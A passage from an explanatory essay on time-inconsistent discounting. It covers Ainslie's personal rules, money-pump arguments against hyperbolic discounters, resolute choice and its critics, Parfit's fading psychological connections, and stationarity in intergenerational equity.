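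Ainslie argues instead that later selves relapse because the first lapse makes them doubt that the rule will last, not because they want to punish the self that lapsed. Keeping a rule that will soon collapse is a waste of effort. Later selves therefore cannot simply choose to forgive the lapse, because they cannot decide to be confident in the rule.

This explanation needs a much weaker threat. Suppose the agent is unsure whether its later selves will all keep the rule or all indulge. It values the first possibility 1.35 more than the second, and it gains 0.15 by taking the 0.6 now. It therefore waits if a lapse would lower its confidence that they will keep the rule by more than 0.15/1.35, or about 11 percentage points. But the explanation applies only to an agent that can't perfectly predict its later choices, because an agent that could would learn nothing from a lapse.

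The agent can also argue that a particular lapse is not evidence of how it will act later. An alcoholic may reason that drinking on New Year's Eve doesn't predict what he will do the rest of the year, and then reason the same way about birthdays and Saturdays. Ainslie thinks that rules are safest when a clear line separates keeping them from breaking them, like the line between some drinking and none. Dieters have no such line, because they have to eat something. Ainslie cites figures showing that most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics stop drinking, but only 5 percent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. This fits his theory, though the body also resists weight loss for reasons unrelated to rules.

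Direct evidence for personal rules is scarce, as Ainslie admits. Kirby and Guastello told a third group of students, who were free to choose each week, that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. These students were more patient than those who chose one at a time without being told this, but less patient than those who made all five choices at once. They may have taken the remark as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Bisin and Hyndman's students were given no such hint. Those with a present bias procrastinated when they had a single task, but managed to control themselves when the task was repeated. Personal rules would produce this pattern, since a single task sets no precedent.

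## Whether inconsistent discounting is irrational

Locks, deadlines and personal rules can help an agent that changes its mind, but this doesn't show whether changing its mind is irrational. Economists usually treat time inconsistency as irrational. Schwarz sees the appeal of this view but is not entirely convinced. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person who is in conflict with his later self, as long as he takes the conflict into account when he plans.

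### A sure loss

The best-known argument that it is irrational has two premises:

1. An agent whose weights slide but are not geometric will accept some series of trades that leaves it with less reward at some steps and more at none.
2. An agent that accepts such a series is irrational.

Philosophers call such a series a money pump. Suppose a naive agent with hyperbolic weights and κ = 1 is going to receive a reward of 60 at step 2 and another 60 at step 3. A trader makes it two offers:

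- Trade A, at step 1: give up 30 at step 2 for an extra 48 at step 3.
- Trade B, at step 2: give up 50 at step 3 for an extra 26 at step 2.

At age 1 the agent's weights for steps 2 and 3 are 1/2 and 1/3, so it values what it gives up in trade A at 15 and what it gains at 16. It accepts, and can now expect 30 at step 2 and 108 at step 3. At age 2 the weights are 1 and 1/2, so it values what it gives up in trade B at 25 and what it gains at 26. It accepts again and ends up with 56 and 58, which is 4 less at step 2 and 2 less at step 3 than if it had made neither trade.

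No geometric agent would accept both trades, because A is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.625 (30/48) and B only if γ is below 0.52 (26/50). *Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed, 2018) shows how to build such a money pump against any agent whose discount weights depend only on delay and are not geometric.

An agent with foresight can protect itself if the trader offers B only to those who have accepted A. A sophisticated agent, using its weights at age 1, values its original rewards at 50, trade A alone at 51, and both trades together at 47.3. It knows it would accept B, so it refuses A.

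But the trader can also offer B whether or not the agent accepted A. The first self then adds 1 to its own total by accepting A, and the second adds 1 to its own by accepting B, whatever the other self does. The sophisticated agent therefore accepts both trades and loses as much as the naive one, even though it foresaw the loss. Ahmed makes the same point about a similar pair of trades.

In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender doubts the second premise. To exploit the agent, a trader must know that it will change its mind and at what prices. The agent may reasonably expect never to meet such a trader, and the mere possibility of a loss does it no harm. Callender adds that philosophers have long disputed a parallel argument that people's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability because people could otherwise accept a series of bets that is sure to lose. One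 reply is that other series of bets would guarantee the same people a gain.

These doubts weaken the inference from exploitability to irrationality, but the agent still ends up with an outcome that both of its selves rank below the one it started with. Any sequence of opportunities with the same payoffs would have this effect, even if nobody meant to exploit the agent.

### What a market can take

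The trader profits because he sells each unit of step-3 reward for 0.625 units of step-2 reward in trade A and buys it back for 0.52 in trade B. He could not profit this way at a single fixed price. At a price of 0.57, for example, the naive agent would first exchange everything for 165.3 units at step 3, then exchange it all back for 94.2 units at step 2. It reverses its choice completely, but its holdings are still worth as much at that price as the original 60 units at each step.

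*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, by Larry Selden and Xiao Wei, describes a general result of this kind, which David Laibson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2007. If people know all the prices, the prices stay fixed, and each self values each step separately and adds up the values, then people cannot become money pumps in a competitive market.

Without the last condition, foresight can cause a loss. In an example by Laibson and Yariv, the first self cares only about consumption at step 3. The richer the second self is, the more it chooses to consume at step 2 and the less at step 3. At some prices, the first self therefore does best to throw away part of its wealth.

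Selden and Wei prove that a market cannot pump agents whose plans are effectively consistent either. Such agents consume the same amounts whether they are naive or sophisticated, and their consumption fits some set of unchanging preferences. The agent that ate its cake in portions of 50, 33.3 and 16.7 is one example, but the rewards need not be logarithmic or even separable between steps.

Someone who can choose which trades to offer can still exploit such an agent. On day 1 the cake eater would give as much as 2.9 units of cake to lock away part of the rest until day 3, and on day 2 it would give as much as 2.75 to open the lock. A locksmith who takes 2.5 units each time leaves it with 48.8, 30.8 and 15.4 units to eat on the three days, which is less on every day than it would eat without the trades. The agent accepts both trades only if it foresees its change of mind well enough to want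 a lock but doesn't foresee that the locksmith will also offer to open it.

### The argument from waste

When trade B comes in any case, the two selves are in a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives each outcome's value to the first self, then to the second.

| | Second self refuses B | Second self accepts B |
|---|---|---|
| First self refuses A | 50, 90 | 46.3, 91 |
| First self accepts A | 51, 84 | 47.3, 85 |

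Each self gains 1 by accepting its own trade, whatever the other does. But the second self loses 6 from trade A, and the first self loses 3.7 from trade B, so both would be better off if both refused.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem that some preferences can lead a person to make a series of decisions that serves their own long-term concerns very badly. One may conclude that an agent should not knowingly choose in a way that leaves all its selves worse off than they would be under a plan it could have kept. This counts against combining inconsistent weights with sophisticated choice, but does not show which of the two is the problem.

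Two people can end up in a prisoner's dilemma without either having irrational tastes. An agent that discounts geometrically avoids such a dilemma between its selves at different times because they agree about which trades to accept. An agent whose selves disagree could also avoid it if it could keep to a plan of refusing both trades.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it adopted that plan, even if it would now prefer to do something else. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen held that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolution when resolute choice gives the best outcome for the selves together. In the example, the second self gets 90 if the agent is resolute and 85 if it is not. David Gauthier defended a similar test, under which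 an agent should keep a plan if doing so leaves the agent better off than it would have been without the plan.

The difficulty is that the second self chooses after the first has refused trade A. By then it has received its share of the benefit, and it can have 90 by refusing trade B or 91 by accepting it. It has no future rewards to lose, unlike each self in the endless game where keeping a rule was worth 4.5 and breaking it 3.3.

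Strotz thought it was not rational to follow a plan just because it used to be the best one. Callender similarly suggests that someone who buys a bright orange car because they preferred one ten years ago seems strange rather than rational.

McClennen and Gauthier would answer that we should judge a way of choosing by its results. Resolute agents get 60 and 60, while agents that always do what seems best at the moment get 56 and 58. Their critics accept these figures but argue that an agent may benefit from being the kind that keeps its plans, and still be irrational to keep a particular plan when the time comes to act on it.

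Even if the defence succeeds, it covers only plans that benefit every self. When the hyperbolic agent can take 100 today or wait for 110 tomorrow, the self in charge loses 8.3 by its own weights if it waits, and gets nothing in return. Waiting isn't mutually beneficial, so the first self still needs a lock or a fine to make the later self wait.

Peter Hammond's work on consistent choice leads to a different conclusion, because it sets two conditions that only an agent with time-consistent weights can always meet. First, an agent's choice should depend only on the outcomes it can still reach. The resolute agent violates this condition by staying loyal to a past resolution. Second, the agent should reach the same outcome whether it decides everything at once or one step at a time. The sophisticated agent violates this condition, because it would accept A and refuse B if it could settle both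 trades at step 1, but it accepts both when it decides step by step.

This argument is strong for someone who already thinks one ranking should govern the agent's whole life. But if each self may have its own ranking, there is little reason to accept the second demand, since two people who take turns deciding would also violate it.

Michael Bratman takes a position in between. He holds that plans matter because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate what they do at different times, but that a past decision alone does not override what a person now prefers. A person can have a reason to persist, however, if at the end of the plan they would be glad to have persisted and would regret having given up. The agent that took the 100 will probably wish a day later that it had waited for the 110, so this test favours waiting, even though waiting is worse by the agent's preferences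 at the time it chooses.

Regret is a problematic test of irrationality because it comes after the early rewards are gone. Callender describes a geometric discounter who spends a fortune on one wild weekend and wakes up on Monday with unpaid bills. This person may regret the weekend too, because the pleasure is over and the bills are still due. If regret shows that a choice was irrational, then some time-consistent agents also choose irrationally. *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, a reply to Callender, also cites evidence that people differ more than researchers had thought in how they value past events, so the test's results may vary from person to person.

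### An infinity of individuals

Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared a person to a family of brothers who share an estate. Each year the oldest brother decides how to divide the income and then dies, leaving control to the next oldest, who has different favourites. The brother in charge may tie up the estate in an irrevocable trust, or give his favourites extra while he still can. Strotz concluded that it makes no sense to ask what "the consumer" wants in such a case, because the answer depends on which brother we ask.

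Brian Hedden has developed this idea into a general theory, in which the requirements of rationality apply only to an agent at a single moment. Each self in the two-trade game could refuse only one of the trades, and each did the best it could. The loss is therefore like that of two rational people in a prisoner's dilemma.

An agent that accepts this theory should plan in the sophisticated way, predicting its later choices as it would any other fact about the world and using a lock if one is available. It has no duty to keep old plans and no reason to think its weights defective. Many naive agents can still be criticised under this theory, because they hold a mistaken belief at a single moment. For example, the constant-horizon agent that never collects in the waiting game expects at every step to collect at the next one, although it has seen itself fail to do so every time.

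Hedden also considers, but rejects, a requirement that a person's most fundamental preferences never change. It would allow someone to switch from coffee ice cream to chocolate, because they may have wanted whichever flavour they would enjoy most all along. Callender objects that we could explain away almost any change in this way, so no observation could show that someone had violated the requirement.

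Derek Parfit treated the separation between selves as a matter of degree. He argued that people have special reason to care about their future selves partly because of psychological connections, such as lasting memories, intentions and character traits. These connections weaken over time, so a person may rationally care less about their distant future.

Ahmed shows that this justification leads to inconsistent weights. Suppose half of a person's connections are memories, which fade at 50 percent a day, and half are character traits, which fade at 20 percent a day. (Ahmed chose such fast rates only for illustration.) Delaying a reward from day 1 to day 2 then leaves 68 percent of its value, but delaying it from day 2 to day 3 leaves 72 percent. The second figure is higher because memories fade faster, so most of the remaining connections are character traits.

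An agent that is unsure of its risk of dying has a similar mixture of weights, but it keeps to its plans because it revises its estimate of that risk as it survives. Parfit's person forms new memories every day, so the mixture stays the same and the weights move forward with the present.

Ahmed takes the fact that such an agent can be exploited as a reason to reject Parfit's justification. A defender could reply that if the agent's selves at different times really are so loosely connected, we should expect their interests to conflict, and a loss from this conflict need not make any of them irrational. The present self would still face moral limits on what it may do. Parfit himself thought that great imprudence could be morally wrong, much as harming another person is.

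### Why the first self's weights should rule

So far, an agent has had to either use geometric weights or change its mind. It can avoid both by freezing its first row of weights, but then its preferences depend on its age, and the self that happened to come first decides how all the others should weigh the future. Ahmed agrees that nobody can exploit such an agent but asks why the length of its past should matter.

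Callender combines this worry with the sure-loss argument to make what he considers the best case for geometric discounting:

1. A reward's position in time is not in itself a reason to value it more or less, so preferences should be time-invariant.
2. Preferences should not expose an agent to exploitation, so they should be time-consistent.
3. Time invariance and time consistency together imply stationarity, and so geometric weights.

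He then rejects the first two premises. His doubts about exploitation apply to the second. He also thinks it is too demanding to hold people to their earlier preferences after they have learned and forgotten things and acquired new tastes.

Against the first premise, Callender argues that time almost never passes without bringing other changes. When he was young, he never filled the tank of his unreliable car, because he did not expect the car to last that long. A person's age is likewise evidence of how long they will live and what they will be able to enjoy. Defenders of the premise reply that it concerns only pure time preferences, which remain after we have accounted for all such information. Callender doubts that we can cleanly separate pure time preferences from those based on this information.

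Some kinds of age-dependent discounting are easier to justify than others. An agent that becomes more patient because it has survived for a long time has learned something relevant. A designer who freezes an artificial agent's discount weights when it is switched on needs some other reason for choosing that moment, such as making its behaviour predictable.

Callender also points out that an agent can meet the geometric standard while caring about almost nothing beyond today. An agent with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24 violates the standard, while one with 1, 0.5 and 0.25 satisfies it, though the two may never face a choice on which they would differ.

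In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene replies to Callender by defending the view that discounting is never rational, so the right standard is to give every step equal weight. Greene accepts that if discounting is rational at all, non-geometric discounting can be rational too. In *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting*, Callender also considers an argument for stationarity from a sharp form of neutrality between times, and again calls the argument valid but contests it.

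Equal weights have all three properties and favor no date. But when an agent's life is endless, they can leave it with no best plan, as in the waiting game. Greene's standard therefore works better for lives that end.

### Twins and oil

Groups face the same choice between keeping their plans and treating all dates alike. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv argued that a group whose members discount at different rates must be time-inconsistent unless one member dictates its choices. In reply, Millner and Heal gave their rule for keeping such a group to its plans and two stories to show when a group should give up time invariance.

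In the first example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday, and a planner gives each of them half, say 100. Ada is impatient and spends a fifth of what she has left each year, while Bertha is patient and spends a twentieth. After ten years Ada has 10.7 and Bertha has 59.9. A time-consistent planner leaves them alone. A time-invariant planner thinks the sisters have an equal claim to what remains, so she takes 24.6 from Bertha and gives it to Ada.

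Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. The date of the inheritance is a natural starting point for the planner, so giving it special status does not seem arbitrary.

In the second story, a country discovers an oil field that will last for generations. Some citizens care a lot about their descendants and others care little. Each generation decides how much oil to extract, and has no reason to give the more patient citizens a greater say merely because many years have passed since the discovery. Millner and Heal therefore expect the country's choices to be time-invariant. They are describing what would probably happen and do not claim that it would be right.

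The stories also suggest when a single agent's first self has a claim to authority over the later ones. If the selves are like the twins, who are present throughout and share in what came before, it makes sense to hold the later selves to the original plan. If they are more like successive generations, the first self has no better claim than any other.

Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which people made choices on behalf of a group. For example, they chose between 105 now and 160 one period later, and then between the same amounts with both delayed by a period. Almost everyone violated stationarity. Millner and Heal note that, because the choices were made in a single sitting, the experiment cannot show whether the participants would have changed their minds.

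### Fairness between generations

A society that plans for all future generations may have a moral reason to give up geometric discounting. Suppose every generation has a well-being of 0.6 in one future and 0.5 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first future is better. Now suppose that after the 23rd generation, well-being falls to 0 forever in the first future and rises to 1 forever in the second. With γ = 0.9, the first future still has the higher discounted sum.

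Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, prove that this does not depend on the particular discount factor. If a stationary criterion changes smoothly with well-being and counts a gain to any generation as an improvement, then what happens before some finite date always decides how it ranks futures in which well-being settles at some level. They also prove that, under weaker conditions, a stationary criterion cannot treat generations equally. If it gives the present generation some weight and then applies the same rule to the generations after it, less and less weight is left for those further away.

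One alternative is Graciela Chichilnisky's criterion, which gives part of the weight to a discounted sum and the rest to the level that well-being approaches in the long run. This criterion is not stationary, so a society that uses it must give up either time consistency or time invariance. If the society remains time-consistent, the discounted part counts for less and less, and eventually only the infinitely distant future matters. If the society instead judges a future by its worst-off generation and remains time-consistent, it is indifferent between any futures in which every generation is better off than the worst-off past one.

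If the society's preferences remain time-invariant, they become time-inconsistent. In a standard model of economic growth, Chichilnisky's criterion has no best plan, because each generation would like to postpone the sacrifices it makes for the distant future, although postponing them forever is worse than eventually making them.

Asheim and colleagues nevertheless insist that "non-stationarity is not irrational". In their view, rationality depends on whether planners know their preferences are not stationary, and on how they deal with it. They recommend choosing the best plan that later generations will follow.

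But their results show that this advice is not always enough. They also study a criterion that discounts generations by how well off they are, giving the worst-off the most weight. Under this criterion, the growth model has a best plan that every generation would be willing to continue. It also has an equilibrium in which each generation uses up part of the capital, and well-being eventually falls towards zero. No single generation can prevent this, so all of its choices are equally bad by the criterion, and that generation has no reason to save.
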